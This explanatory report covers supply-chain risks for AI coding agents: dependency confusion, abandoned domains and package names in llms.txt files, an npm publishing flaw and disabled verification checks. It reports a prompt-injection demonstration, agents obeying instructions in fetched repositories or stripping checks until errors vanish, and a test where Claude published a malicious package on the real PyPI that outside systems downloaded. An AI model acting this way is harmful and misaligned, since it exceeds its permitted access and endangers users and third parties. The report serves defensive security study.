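Apt's manual uses "pin" in a weaker sense, for a line in a preferences file that changes a version's priority. An agent might write a rule that gives everything from NodeSource priority 600. As long as the repository is reachable, apt then chooses NodeSource's 22.11.0 over Ubuntu's 18.19.1, which has priority 500. But if NodeSource's list is missing, the rule matches nothing, and apt installs Ubuntu's version as before. To prevent this, the agent would have to give Ubuntu's `nodejs` package a negative priority, so that apt has no other version to install.

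An agent can also check what would be installed before it installs anything. `apt-cache policy nodejs` prints the version apt would choose and the other available versions, with the source and priority of each. For pip, combining `--dry-run`, `--ignore-installed` and `--report` lists what it would install. Even running `node --version` afterwards would catch the mistake in this example, though that check is less useful when a package from the wrong publisher has the expected version number.

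### A public index beside a private one

Losing a source lowers the installed version in the Node.js example, but adding one can raise it. In a *dependency confusion* attack, an attacker publishes a package on a public registry with the same name as a company's private package and a higher version number, and the company's machines install the public one.

Suppose a company keeps its own Python packages on an internal index, among them `acme-billing` 1.4.0. An agent is installing a project that needs `acme-billing` and a public package that the internal index lacks. The installation fails, so the agent adds `--extra-index-url https://pypi.org/simple` and tries again. While nobody has used the name `acme-billing` on PyPI, this works as intended:

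max ({1.4.0} ∪ ∅) = 1.4.0

Then a stranger publishes `acme-billing` 99.0.0 on PyPI. The next installation on a new machine gives

max ({1.4.0} ∪ {99.0.0}) = 99.0.0

The internal index is still online and has the right package, and the command hasn't changed. The attacker only had to learn the package's name and choose a high version number. If the agent saved the extra index in `pip.conf`, every later installation on the machine carries the same risk.

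Alex Birsan, a security researcher, made the attack widely known in *Dependency Confusion* (2021). Birsan collected the names of companies' private packages, many from code the companies had accidentally exposed, and published harmless test packages under those names on npm, PyPI and RubyGems. The test code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. A real attack followed in December 2022, when someone registered `torchtriton` on PyPI. The test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package of that name from PyTorch's own index, and people who installed those builds with pip got the attacker's version instead. They had followed PyTorch's instructions, and an agent following the same instructions would have installed the attacker's version too.

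Some private indexes can hide public packages that have the same name as an internal one, but this doesn't help if pip also checks PyPI directly. A participant in Python's *Dependency notation including the index URL* discussion says that pip will "unmask" the hidden package as soon as another index offers it, and that people are unlikely to find out until someone else's release has replaced their own. This can happen because a package name identifies one project within a single index but not across several. According to Python's packaging proposals, an installer that finds the name in two places can't determine which project the user means.

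Pipenv, another Python package manager, therefore stopped supporting unrestricted extra indexes. Pipenv's *Specifying Package Indexes* instead tells users to state which index a package comes from, and it quotes pip's warning that the extra-index option is unsafe for private packages. uv can also tie a package to an index, and its default order already protects `acme-billing` if the internal index comes first and has the package.

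uv's protection has gaps that matter for agents. If the company moves its internal index and the old server answers 404 to every request, uv concludes that the index doesn't have `acme-billing` and looks on PyPI. No setting changes this. An outdated address can thus expose a project to dependency confusion even though its configuration once put the indexes in a safe order.

uv used to go on to the next index when the internal one rejected its login, including when credentials were missing. Blue changed it to stop there instead in *Make uv's first-index strategy more secure by default*. But according to Astral, some servers, such as GitLab's package index, can forward a request without credentials to a public index such as PyPI instead of rejecting it. uv then receives a public package through the private address and doesn't look for credentials, because the request succeeded. This could easily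 happen to an agent working in a sandbox without the company's access token. Setting `authenticate = "always"` for the index makes uv report an error if it can't find any credentials.

An outage can also make pip install the wrong package, because pip has long skipped any index it can't reach and continued with the others. If the internal index goes down for an hour, pip will install a stranger's `acme-billing` 0.1 from PyPI during that time, since no higher version is available.

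Pinning `acme-billing==1.4.0` protects against a stranger who publishes only version 99.0.0. But if the stranger also publishes a version 1.4.0, both files satisfy the pin and pip may install either. A lockfile with hashes would block the stranger's file in all these cases, if someone created the lockfile while pip still chose the internal package. An agent that regenerates the lockfile after adding the public index would record the hash of the wrong package.

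### What agents choose in practice

Two studies show which packages and versions agents write into projects. Both use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub, and cover only projects with more than 100 stars.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* covers 117,062 changes to the files in which projects list their dependencies, 53,277 made by agents and 63,785 by humans. The rate of vulnerable versions was 2.5% for agents and 1.6% for humans, counting only flaws that were already public when the pull request opened.

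A patched release was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31% of the humans', so both groups usually had a safer option. But agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, a net increase of 98, while humans' changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659, a net reduction of 1,316.

The human figures are at best a rough comparison, because the two groups may have been doing different work. Human pull requests averaged 9.6 dependency changes, compared with 1.6 for agents. Some of the human pull requests may have been large maintenance updates to remove old vulnerabilities, which would explain much of the net gain. The researchers say they don't know whether the tasks were comparable.

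The figures from Twist and Zhang look more reassuring but are consistent with the vulnerability figures. New dependencies appear in only 1.3% of agents' pull requests, and 75% of the added packages have a version requirement. The 1.3% is a share of pull requests, most of which don't involve dependencies, while the 2.5% is a share of the versions that agents added or updated. A dependency with a version requirement can also be vulnerable, since the requirement may specify a release with a known flaw.

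The studies report very different numbers of additions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* classes 45% of the agents' changes, about 24,000, as additions. That is more than eleven times the 2,128 that Twist and Zhang found in much the same data. The larger study covers seven package systems instead of four languages, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap. Both studies extracted packages from fragments of changed files by matching text patterns, which can miss some additions and may count others twice. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, although 2,847 of them imported outside libraries in new code. Many of those libraries were probably in the projects already, but 9 still looks low, so the 1.3% may be an underestimate.

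The 75% figure is also weaker evidence of pinning than it seems, because Twist and Zhang counted any version requirement, including loose ones such as `pandas<2.0`, which accepts almost any old release. The rate was 100% for TypeScript, JavaScript and Go (whose dependency file requires a version), 82.5% for Python and 46.9% for C#. Only an exact version or a narrow range would have stopped the substitutions described above, and Twist and Zhang don't report how many requirements were that strict.

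Both studies examine what an agent wrote in a project's dependency files. They don't measure version changes caused by a fallback, which can change what gets installed without changing those files. In the `acme-billing` example, the project's requirement stays the same when the stranger's package appears. In the Node.js example, the wrong version is of a system program that the project's dependency list doesn't normally include. A lockfile might record the `acme-billing` change, but Twist and Zhang left lockfiles out because most of their entries are packages the project doesn't use directly.

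Researchers could measure the effect by giving an agent the same task twice, once with every source working and once with one source blocked, and comparing the version and origin of each installed package. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes a benchmark that would score the versions an agent chooses for known vulnerabilities and compliance with a policy. However, the benchmark would install the packages under controlled conditions after the agent finishes its changes, so the agent's reaction to a failed source would not affect the score.

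## Abandoned names and redirected addresses that others can claim

Installation guides go on listing names in their install commands after the owners have stopped paying for the domain, deleted the project from a hosting service or renamed the account. Some guides list a name that nobody has ever registered. Li and Gao call all of these *dangling references*. Whoever claims such a name decides what the guide's readers install, and claiming it costs at most the price of a domain.

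### How a name changes hands

Suppose the maker of `exampledb` used to offer an installation script on its own domain, and an old guide still gives the command

`curl -sSf https://exampledb.dev/install.sh | sh`

Suppose an agent uses a command that downloads a script from a company's domain and runs it, but the company has moved the script elsewhere and let the domain expire. The company usually has some weeks to recover the domain, and after that anyone can buy it. While nobody owns it, the command fails with `Could not resolve host`. If a stranger buys the domain and puts a script at the same path, the same command downloads and runs the stranger's script. HTTPS doesn't reveal the change, because certificate authorities generally check only that the applicant currently controls the domain.

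A model can also produce a domain that no one has ever registered. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls registering such domains *phantom squatting*.

Hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify give each project an address like `exampledb.vercel.app`. If the owner deletes the project, another customer may be able to claim the name, and an agent that uses the old address will then get whatever that customer has published instead of a 404 page. The risk is worse if a company has made an address on its own domain, such as `install.exampledb.com`, an alias for the hosting address. If the company deletes the project but forgets to remove the alias, whoever claims the hosting address can serve files under the company's domain. Checking who owns `exampledb.com` would not reveal the problem, because the company still owns it. Some hosting services prevent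 this kind of takeover by making customers prove that they control a domain before using it.

When a GitHub account is renamed, GitHub redirects the old address, so a `git clone` of it still fetches the right project, perhaps with a one-line notice. If a stranger registers the old account name and creates a project with the same name, the redirect stops and the command fetches the stranger's code. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular combinations of owner and project names, and Li and Gao found no moved build plugin whose old account name was available.

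Unused package names are the cheapest to claim because publishing on PyPI or npm is free. A guide may contain one because the vendor later renamed the package or the writer mistyped the name.

| What a stranger claims | What the agent sees before | What the agent sees after | What still looks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expired domain | `Could not resolve host` | The script downloads and runs | The vendor's old domain, with a valid certificate |
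| An abandoned hosting address | The hosting service's 404 page | The script downloads and runs | A familiar hosting service, or the vendor's own domain |
| A renamed account's old name | The right project, through a redirect | A project with the same name | The owner and project named in the guide |
| An unused package name | `No matching distribution found` | `Successfully installed` | The main registry and the name in the guide |

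The command stays the same after a takeover, and it may come straight from the vendor's website. With domains, hosting addresses and package names, a command that failed before the takeover works afterwards, and an agent will probably treat the earlier error as a temporary fault. The renamed account is arguably the most dangerous of the four, because the command works throughout and no error prompts anyone to correct the guide.

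### How this differs from prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker writes the instruction that the agent follows. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a demonstration by the security firm Tenet, which planted a fake bug report where coding agents would read it. Under the heading "Resolution", Tenet included an instruction to run an npm package that it controlled, and agents at more than 100 companies ran the package.

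With a dangling reference, the vendor writes the instruction in good faith, and it may be correct when it is published. The danger comes later, when the owner abandons the name and someone else claims it. Alon Hertz, who led the public discussion of the llms.txt experiment described below, makes this distinction in an interview quoted by a reader in the comments under *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026).

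An attacker who claims an abandoned name doesn't need to edit anything the agent reads. A filter that looks for suspicious text will find an ordinary install command, and a rule to trust only the vendor's own pages will let that command through. The attacker can also put further instructions in the package's README or the project's files. In a small test by Spira and colleagues, most runs that fetched the wrong repository went on to obey instructions inside it, which suggests that this would often work.

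Neglected references also seem far more common than planted instructions, at least in files written for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) searched 584,107 such files for text aimed at taking control of a model. Only ten matched the most severe category, and six of those were false alarms, such as technical articles about how language models work. The other four included a joke about poisoning crawler logs and a researcher's clearly labelled test. Common Crawl used fixed search phrases, so it will have missed some planted instructions. But even if it missed many, they would still be much rarer than the unowned names in the llms.txt experiment, which appeared in about one file in seventy.

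### Early tests with claimed names

Since at least 2024, researchers have registered package names that models invent. Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and recorded the nonexistent packages they named. One recurring name was `huggingface-cli`, supposedly a tool for the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024. Willison (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads within three months.

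The download count shows demand for the name, but not that models created that demand. Hugging Face's real tool came in a package with a different name, but people ran it by typing `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily have guessed that the package was called that too. The count also includes copies made by mirrors and security scanners, and repeated installs by the same build machine.

In January 2026 the security firm Aikido reported that an invented npm name, `react-codeshift`, had been copied into 237 repositories. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The repository count gives little indication of how many machines tried to install the package, but the case shows how an invented name can outlast the conversation that produced it. Once somebody saves the name in a file, every agent that reads the file gets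 the same wrong name, regardless of what its own model would have generated.

An attacker who wants to exploit a model's errors has to find out which names the model repeats. If agents copy the name from a document, the attacker only has to read the same document, and nearly all the agents that follow it will use that name.

### The llms.txt experiment

An `llms.txt` file summarises a website for AI systems and links to its main pages. Some sites add a fuller version, `llms-full.txt`. On a software product's website, either file may contain installation commands.

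In August 2026, researchers at Pandex, an Israeli start-up, reported on their search for dangling references in these files. They scanned the websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies (the 500 largest US companies by revenue) and large technology firms, and collected more than 8,000 files from 6,214 live domains. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, referred to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. The package names were for the registries PyPI, npm, RubyGems, Packagist, NuGet (for .NET) and crates.io (for Rust). Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* quotes Pandex as saying the domains included expired `.dev` and `.io` registrations and abandoned addresses at the hosting services Render, Vercel, Fly and Netlify.

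TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives several possible reasons for the unowned names: human error, bad copying, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation in which a model had invented a name. The last is plausible because 1.43% of files in Common Crawl's sample contained traces of a chatbot's answer, most often an unfilled placeholder such as one for the company's name.

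The researchers then registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted Pandex's server when someone installed them. They soon received a call from a Fortune 500 company, followed by a few dozen more from other large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent appeared in those records.

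A separate test supports the link between documentation and installs. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the research, reports that Pandex tried five configurations of leading models in two command-line agents. Given a task that mentioned only a vendor's name, agents sometimes looked up the vendor's documentation on their own and installed the unowned package listed there. Without a success rate, the test can't show how common this behaviour is, but it does show that an agent given only a vendor's name can end up installing a stranger's code.

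Published accounts of the experiment give different figures, but most are consistent because they count different things. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, explains one of the figures by linking 227 install commands to the 120 affected files.

| Figure | What it counts | Account |
|---|---|---|
| About 15,000 | Companies in the survey | 三村 |
| 6,214 | Live domains | Schneier, 三村 |
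| 8,265 | Files collected | Schneier, Heaton |
| 8,565 | Files collected | Tom's Hardware, 三村 |
| 120 | Files with at least one unowned name | Schneier, Heaton |
| 227 | Install commands in the 120 files | Heaton |
| 237 or slightly more | Packages, domains and subdomains that a stranger could claim | 三村 |
| Four minutes | Time until the first call from a Fortune 500 company | 三村 |
| Under an hour | Time until a call from another Fortune 500 company | 三村 |

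The two file totals, 8,265 and 8,565, differ by a single digit, so one is probably a copying error. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because 120 files are 1.5% of the first total and 1.4% of the second. There are probably more references (237) than install commands (227) because some setup steps point to a web address without installing a package.

The 6,214 domains are probably only those on which the researchers found a file. If each site has at most two such files, the 8,265 files came from at least 4,133 sites, or two-thirds of the domains. Other surveys found the file on at most 28% of sites, so two-thirds would be unusually high if the 6,214 domains included sites without one. If they include only sites that published a file for AI systems, 1.9% of those sites (120 of 6,214) had an unowned name in it. The rate for all llms.txt files is likely to be lower, because website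 builders and plugins generate two-thirds of those in Common Crawl's sample from templates, and most such sites have no software to install.

### The package named after Clerk's command

The researchers found a name that someone else had already claimed. Clerk, which sells login systems for websites, had documentation for AI agents that included a command developers could run with `npx`. `npx` comes with npm and runs a command from a package, which it can fetch from the registry if the package isn't on the machine.

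The problem arose because the command in Clerk's `@clerk/eslint-plugin` package has a different name from the package. If the package is installed, `npx` runs the command. Otherwise, `npx` treats the command's name as a package name and looks for it on npm, where no such package existed until a stranger published one. Clerk has since corrected its documentation to include the package name in the command.

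OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, describes a package called `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`, which the database listed on 24 July 2026. Its only working code was two scripts, one to run before installation and one after. Each script sent the user's login name, the computer's name, the current folder and the time to an anonymous web address over an unencrypted connection. OSV classifies the package as malicious and calls it a reconnaissance probe.

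The payload was therefore mild compared with the credential-stealing code that attackers often publish. It collected about as much as a security researcher might gather to prove that an attack works, and the web address contained `depconf`, presumably short for dependency confusion, so the person behind it may have been seeking a reward. But outsiders could not have known that, and the owner could have replaced the probe with something worse at any time. npm 12, released that same month, would have blocked both scripts by default, but it would not protect a user who asks `npx` to run a command and gets the stranger's program instead.

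Other people were trying similar names. OSV's *MAL-2026-5385* (June 2026) describes a package aimed at organisations that refer internally to an unregistered package called `clerk-auth`. The entry advises treating any computer that installed the package as fully compromised.

Hertz and colleagues call the Clerk case the cleanest proof of their argument, because the vendor's own instructions contained the command and only the registered name was missing. The case is good evidence that attackers or bounty hunters look for unregistered names, but it doesn't establish that the probe reached an agent or that the probe's author found the name in Clerk's llms.txt file. The author could also have found it in the real package, where anyone can read it.

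### What the process records prove

If Claude Code opens a shell and the shell runs pip, the operating system records which program started which. A package that runs code during installation can read this chain and report it. This makes Pandex's evidence much stronger than Lanyado's download count, which couldn't be used to tell agents from people or mirrors.

A chain that contains Claude Code shows that the program launched the installation. It doesn't show which model chose the command, because some agent programs can run other companies' models. Zhou and colleagues, for example, ran Claude Code with Qwen3.5-Plus. The chain also doesn't show whether a person approved the installation or where the agent found the package name, which could appear in the vendor's ordinary web pages, a README file or the user's own project. Pandex's separate test shows that agents can find the name in documentation,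 but each real installation may have had a different origin.

It is also hard to know who owned the machines. If the researchers identified companies by network address, some calls could have come from customers' software on servers rented from Amazon or Microsoft, which are both Fortune 500 companies. Others could have come from security firms, which automatically install new packages to see what they do. OSV's entry on the Clerk package includes contributions from Amazon's scanning service and from a project that flagged the package for the commands it executed.

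Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a security test at Anthropic in which Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Claude created an email address and a PyPI account, then published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. The package was online for about an hour, and in that time 15 systems outside the test downloaded it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs and analyses new packages. An agent claimed the unregistered name in this case, which suggests that attackers could also automate the search for such names.

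The four-minute call in Pandex's experiment deserves some suspicion for the same reason. Suppose the packages received 36 calls in all, at random times over a single day. That is one every 40 minutes on average, and the chance of a first call within four minutes would be

1 − e^(−4/40) ≈ 10%

The chance would be even smaller over a longer period. This is only a rough guide because calls may cluster, but a scanner that reacts to every new package would explain a very early call at least as well as an agent that happened to need the package. A process record naming a coding agent for that call would show that an agent made it, but the report that Schneier quotes links Claude, Codex and Hermes to the installations as a group.

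None of this undermines the main finding. An ordinary scanner would have no reason to start pip through Codex, so the calls with an agent in the chain probably came from agents at work, although a few may have come from researchers testing agents. Nobody knows how many agents read the same instructions and didn't install the package, so a few dozen calls can't show how often agents follow such instructions. But they do show that an attacker could get code onto machines at several large companies with very little effort.

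### Whether agents read these files

Studies of web traffic find that hardly anything reads llms.txt, which seems at first to contradict the experiment. The largest, *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026), used traffic data from 137,210 domains whose owners use the analytics service Ahrefs. About 38,000 had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Semrush, a marketing software company, monitored one site's logs for two months and found no visits from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity or Google's AI service, according to Common Crawl's summary of the study.

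Semrush was looking for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for training or search, whereas a coding agent fetches a page when a task requires it. In Linehan's data, the remaining 3% of files received about 22,000 requests, 10.5% of them from agents and their supporting services. Claude Code fetched the files more often than any AI search engine or chat assistant did. The count may miss some agents, since 14.9% of the requests came from unidentified programs, and an agent that downloads a file with a general tool such as `curl` does not have to identify itself.

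Agents also didn't look for `llms.txt` on sites that lacked one. They seem to request it when a link, an index or the user directs them to it. This fits the explanation from Google's John Mueller that the file is a temporary aid for AI coding tools reading developer documentation. It may have many readers on a popular programming tool's website but will probably never have one on a restaurant's. Linehan leaves open whether agents concentrate on developer documentation. The study counts only `llms.txt`, so it misses every request for `llms-full.txt`, the fuller version, which Pandex also searched.

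The two sets of results are compatible because an attacker needs only one file that contains an unowned name and that agents regularly read. The traffic studies are a reason not to multiply Pandex's 120 affected files by a typical number of visits, since most files may get none. They also make it more likely that some of the installations began with an ordinary documentation page rather than an llms.txt file. The result for the user would be the same, but a company that corrected only its llms.txt file would not fix the problem.

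Errors may also survive because few people read a file meant for machines, and nobody complains when a line in it is wrong. Common Crawl found that the llms.txt file of `proform.com` listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, although the site's access rules allowed it. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 110 websites of hosting companies that publish an llms.txt file and reports that none had a control that would detect a change to it. An outside audit can't rule out internal monitoring, so "none" may be too strong. Even a monitor that detects edits would miss a takeover, because the file doesn't change when a name it mentions gets a new owner.

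If an install instruction names a package that doesn't exist and a stranger later claims the name, a developer who pastes the instruction gets the stranger's package without an error, just as an agent would. Heaton argues that such mistakes were always harmless when developers were the readers, because a person who sees that a package doesn't exist looks for the right one, but this is true only while the name is unclaimed. Birsan's dependency confusion test succeeded in 2021, well before coding agents were in wide use. Agents increase the risk mainly because they follow such instructions often, and frequently without anyone reading the name first.

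Checking a name's history also has limits. Heaton suggests looking at a package's downloads, releases and code repository, since a name registered last week to catch agents will have little history. This should work against most newly claimed package names, but it works less well for a domain or a renamed account, whose old reputation survives in search results, tutorials and the model's memory. A domain for sale can also appear to be in use. In Common Crawl's sample, 2.54% of the llms.txt files advertised the domain they were on, and those generated by the domain seller GoDaddy all had the title and summary that the format calls for. An agent that only tested whether such a domain responded would have found nothing wrong.

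### Publishing rights tied to a name

A registry can also contain a dangling reference that neither the user nor the agent can see. npm's *Trusted Publishing* lets a project release new package versions directly from its build process on GitHub, without storing a password. The maintainer enters the project's GitHub address in the package's settings, and npm accepts new versions from that address.

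Bloom Security found that npm's Trusted Publishing identified a GitHub repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable and that an attacker would not have needed stolen credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

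The flaw most likely depended on reusable names. Suppose a maintainer renames the GitHub account `exampledb-io` but leaves the old address in npm's settings. A stranger registers `exampledb-io`, creates a repository with the old name and starts a build there. Because npm compares only names, it accepts the stranger's upload as a new version of the real package. Checking a permanent repository ID would prevent this, since the stranger's repository would have a different ID.

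This is worse for users than the other takeovers because none of the names in their commands has lapsed. The package is still the right one on the right registry, with its full history of releases and downloads. Looking it up before installing it, as Heaton advises, would make it seem more trustworthy. An agent that runs `npm install` without an exact version would normally get the new release, and existing users might get it at their next update.

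The scale was probably modest. The affected packages had a little over 10 million downloads in total, an average of roughly 7,000 each, which is small by npm's standards. But a few packages may account for many of those downloads, and even a little-used package can be a dependency of a popular one.

Bloom also measured how many packages agents install. On a typical company computer, agents installed about 70 packages a month, and on some developers' machines the number approached 350. These figures leave out the further packages that each one brings in. Bloom's individual rates are roughly consistent with them: the average computer runs three agents, each of which installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, so over 30 days the expected range is

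3 × 0.3 × 30 = 27 to 3 × 1.2 × 30 = 108

The numbers come from Bloom's work with dozens of organisations, which may use agents more than most. They still suggest that attackers would have regular opportunities even if only a small share of names were claimable. Bloom says it stopped one customer's agent from installing an affected package. An affected package is one that a stranger could have published a new version of, so the incident is evidence that the customer was exposed, but not that anyone had attacked the package.

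## Sources installed without verification

If an address is wrong, the package manager can still prevent a bad install by checking the server, the package list, the file or the build that produced it, and rejecting whatever doesn't match. These checks prove different things, so a source that passes one may fail another, and none of them shows that the code is harmless.

### What each check proves

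On an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to show that it controls the name in the address, and encryption keeps anyone along the route from changing the data. According to pip's *HTTPS Certificates*, pip verifies certificates by default to prevent interception. Without this check, encryption gives little protection, because an interceptor can present a certificate too. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008), a study of ten package managers, found that yum used encryption without verifying certificates. Even a valid certificate does not show how the files got onto the server.

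A repository signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the package list. Since it doesn't matter which server delivers a signed list, the Debian Wiki treats HTTPS as optional for apt repositories. According to APT's manual, the signature should stop interception and attacks through a compromised mirror, but it can't stop an attacker who compromises the main server where the signing happens or steals the key.

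A matching hash shows that a file has the same bytes as the file originally hashed, so its value depends on where the expected hash came from. PyPI supplies hashes along with its download links, and pip compares them, but whoever controls the index can replace both the file and the hash. Presumably because of this, pip's *Secure installs* warns that pip does not check for remote tampering by default, although pip does verify certificates. A hash stored in the project's own files is independent of the index. Such a hash protects against a compromise of PyPI or the certificate system, according to Debian's *repeatable-installs.md*, a copy of a page from pip's manual.

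A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which code repository and build process produced a package. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and uploads a package from another computer, the attestation will be missing or show the wrong repository. The client can catch this only if it knows which repository to expect and rejects packages without an attestation. The names in an attestation can also mislead, since an attacker who exploited the flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing would have built the package in a repository with the familiar owner and project names.

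### Settings that turn the checks off

| Setting | What it removes | Why people use it | A narrower fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| apt: `trusted=yes` | The need for a valid signature, and the warnings | The key is missing or the operator has replaced it | Get the current key |
| apt: `check-valid-until=no` | The expiry date on the package list | An archived release has an expired list | Set it only for the archive |
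| pip: `--trusted-host` | The certificate check | An internal server uses a certificate pip doesn't know | Give pip the certificate with `--cert` |
| pip: deleting the hashes | The comparison with recorded files | A new package has no recorded hash | Add the missing hash |
| curl: `-k` or `--insecure` | The certificate check | The same as for `--trusted-host` | Give curl the certificate with `--cacert` |
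| Go: `GOSUMDB=off` | The public database of hashes | The database can't see private code | List the private addresses in `GOPRIVATE` |
| Go: `GOINSECURE` | The certificate check, for direct downloads | An internal server has no valid certificate | Install a valid certificate |

With `allow-insecure=yes`, apt accepts an unsigned repository but still prints warnings, while `trusted=yes` removes the warnings as well. If a repository loses a valid signature, apt stops even if the user has allowed unsigned repositories, and continues only if `allow-downgrade-to-insecure=yes` is also set. This is sensible because a signature that disappears is more suspicious than one that never existed. An agent that adds options until the error goes away will remove this safeguard too. If the repository's address begins with `http://`, `trusted=yes` removes the only protection the source had.

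Most of these settings were introduced to solve real problems, and old tutorials recommend them because they work. JFrog, which sells software for running private registries, has a help page on pip certificate errors that first advises readers to examine the certificate and, if it is valid, pass it to pip. The page then offers `--trusted-host` as a workaround, and a reader in a hurry can skip straight to that command. A ShellHacks tutorial on the same errors goes further and tells readers to list PyPI and its download server as trusted hosts in `pip.conf`, which removes the certificate check from every later install. One reader commented that the cause was a wrong system date, which fell outside the certificate's validity period. Correcting the date would have fixed the error, but the reader had also found that `--trusted-host` made it disappear.

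A single hash in a pip requirements file turns on hash checking for the whole installation, so adding one package without a hash makes the install fail. In pip's user research, one person found the error messages "too annoying and loud" and had trouble matching file names to hashes. An agent can resolve the error by finding the missing hash or, more easily, by deleting all the others, which turns hash checking off.

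Turning off a check can also be reasonable if the setting covers only the source that needs it. An archive of an old Debian release no longer changes, so its expired list will never be replaced. Debian's *sources.list.5.xml*, the source text of an apt manual page, gives historic archives as a reason to disable the expiry check. But many tutorials disable it in apt's global configuration, which turns it off for every source on the machine. `GOSUMDB=off` is similarly broad, whereas `GOPRIVATE` can limit the exemption to the company's own code.

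Curl's `-k` option is the riskiest setting in practice because people so often pipe curl's output into a shell. Anyone who can intercept the connection can then supply the script, and the shell runs it before anybody has seen it. Rust's install command adds a little protection with `--proto '=https'`, which makes curl refuse unencrypted connections.

Setup benchmarks score whether the software runs, so it is hard to tell from them how often current agents turn these checks off. The agent that changed checksum settings while trying to install Prometheus is only one case. To measure the rate, researchers would have to record the options of every command an agent runs.

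### The key for a new source

To check a vendor's signature, apt needs the vendor's key, which users typically get from the same place as the packages. In Simplified Guide's *How to add an APT repository on Debian*, the key and packages for Docker, a container program, both come from `download.docker.com`. Someone who controls that host during the first install can supply a false key and a false package list signed with it, and every signature will be valid. For that install, the user can rely only on the encrypted connection, as with a script from a web page.

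The genuine key protects a machine once it is installed. Suppose a machine has the genuine key for `exampledb`, and a stranger later buys the vendor's expired domain. The stranger can copy the old packages but can't sign a new package list with that key, so apt rejects the new list. A machine that an agent sets up a week later has no earlier key, so it downloads the stranger's key from the stranger's server and accepts the packages there without an error.

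The first machine is also at risk if an agent tries to repair it. When apt reports a signature error, the agent looks for the vendor's current key, which is the right response if the vendor really has replaced its key. But if the agent gets the key from the domain that changed hands, it completes the takeover. The error looks the same in both cases, so the agent can tell them apart only by whether somebody other than the domain's present owner confirms the new key.

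Vendors can provide that confirmation by distributing new keys in a package, as the Debian Wiki recommends. The machine receives the new key through a package list signed with the old one, so an attacker who controls only the domain can't replace the key. The safest way to get the first key is from a source the machine already has, and APT's manual suggests that a vendor can ask a distribution to carry its key as a package. A key's *fingerprint*, a short hash that identifies it, can also confirm the key if it comes from an independent source, but it adds almost no assurance if it is on the same website as the key.

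### One key for every source

Tutorials used to add keys with `apt-key`, which put them in apt's global store, so a key added for one repository could also sign for others. Linux Uprising (2021) explains that apt's developers deprecated the command for this reason, and that Debian 11 and Ubuntu 22.04 were to be the last versions with it. On newer systems the command fails, so an agent following an old tutorial has to replace it. The agent can tie the key to one source with `signed-by`, or copy the key into the global store by hand, which recreates the risk.

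A contributor to a Debian mailing list (2023) doubted that `signed-by` improves security much, because every repository a user adds gets full administrator rights anyway. The Debian Wiki concedes this for malicious repositories, since any package can run a script that changes apt's settings or adds more keys. A malicious vendor could therefore take over a machine through its next ordinary update, whichever keys apt accepts for Debian's packages.

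Restricting a key with `signed-by` helps against someone who has stolen a vendor's key but doesn't control the vendor's server. If the key is accepted globally, the thief can run a dishonest Debian mirror, sign a false package list and attack any machine that trusts the key and uses the mirror. With `signed-by`, the key works only for the vendor's own repository, so the thief must also get between the machine and that repository. The restriction also helps when an agent abandons a failed attempt, since it may delete the source line and forget the key. The machine can still accept packages from other sources signed with a key left in the global store, but a key that only the deleted line referred to has no effect. This is probably the more common benefit, because agents try and discard many settings.

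### Attacks through mirrors

A signature on each package isn't enough to protect users from a malicious mirror. Cappos and colleagues considered an attacker who can answer a package manager's requests but has no signing key. Three of the ten package managers they studied used no signatures, so a mirror could send them anything. Yum and urpmi checked a signature on each package but not on the list describing the packages. A malicious mirror could therefore falsely list an old, vulnerable but correctly signed package as a dependency of a program, and anyone installing the program would also install the vulnerable package.

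Apt and two others signed the top-level list, which prevented both tricks. A mirror could still serve a complete old list with its original, valid signature. In a *replay attack*, the mirror serves a list older than one the client has already seen. In a *freeze attack*, it keeps serving the same list after newer ones are released. Either way, the user gets genuine software with vulnerabilities that the attacker knows about.

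Becoming a mirror turned out to be easy. The researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with a fictitious administrator, and rented a server for $200 a month. Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE all accepted it as an official mirror, and requests arrived from military and government computers, among others. The researchers served correct files and used 13 days of CentOS traffic to estimate how many clients an attacker could have compromised with 25 exploitable old package versions:

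| What the package manager allowed | Estimated compromised clients in 13 days |
|---|---|
| Any package the mirror chose | About 3,600 |
| Old packages from different dates | About 900 |
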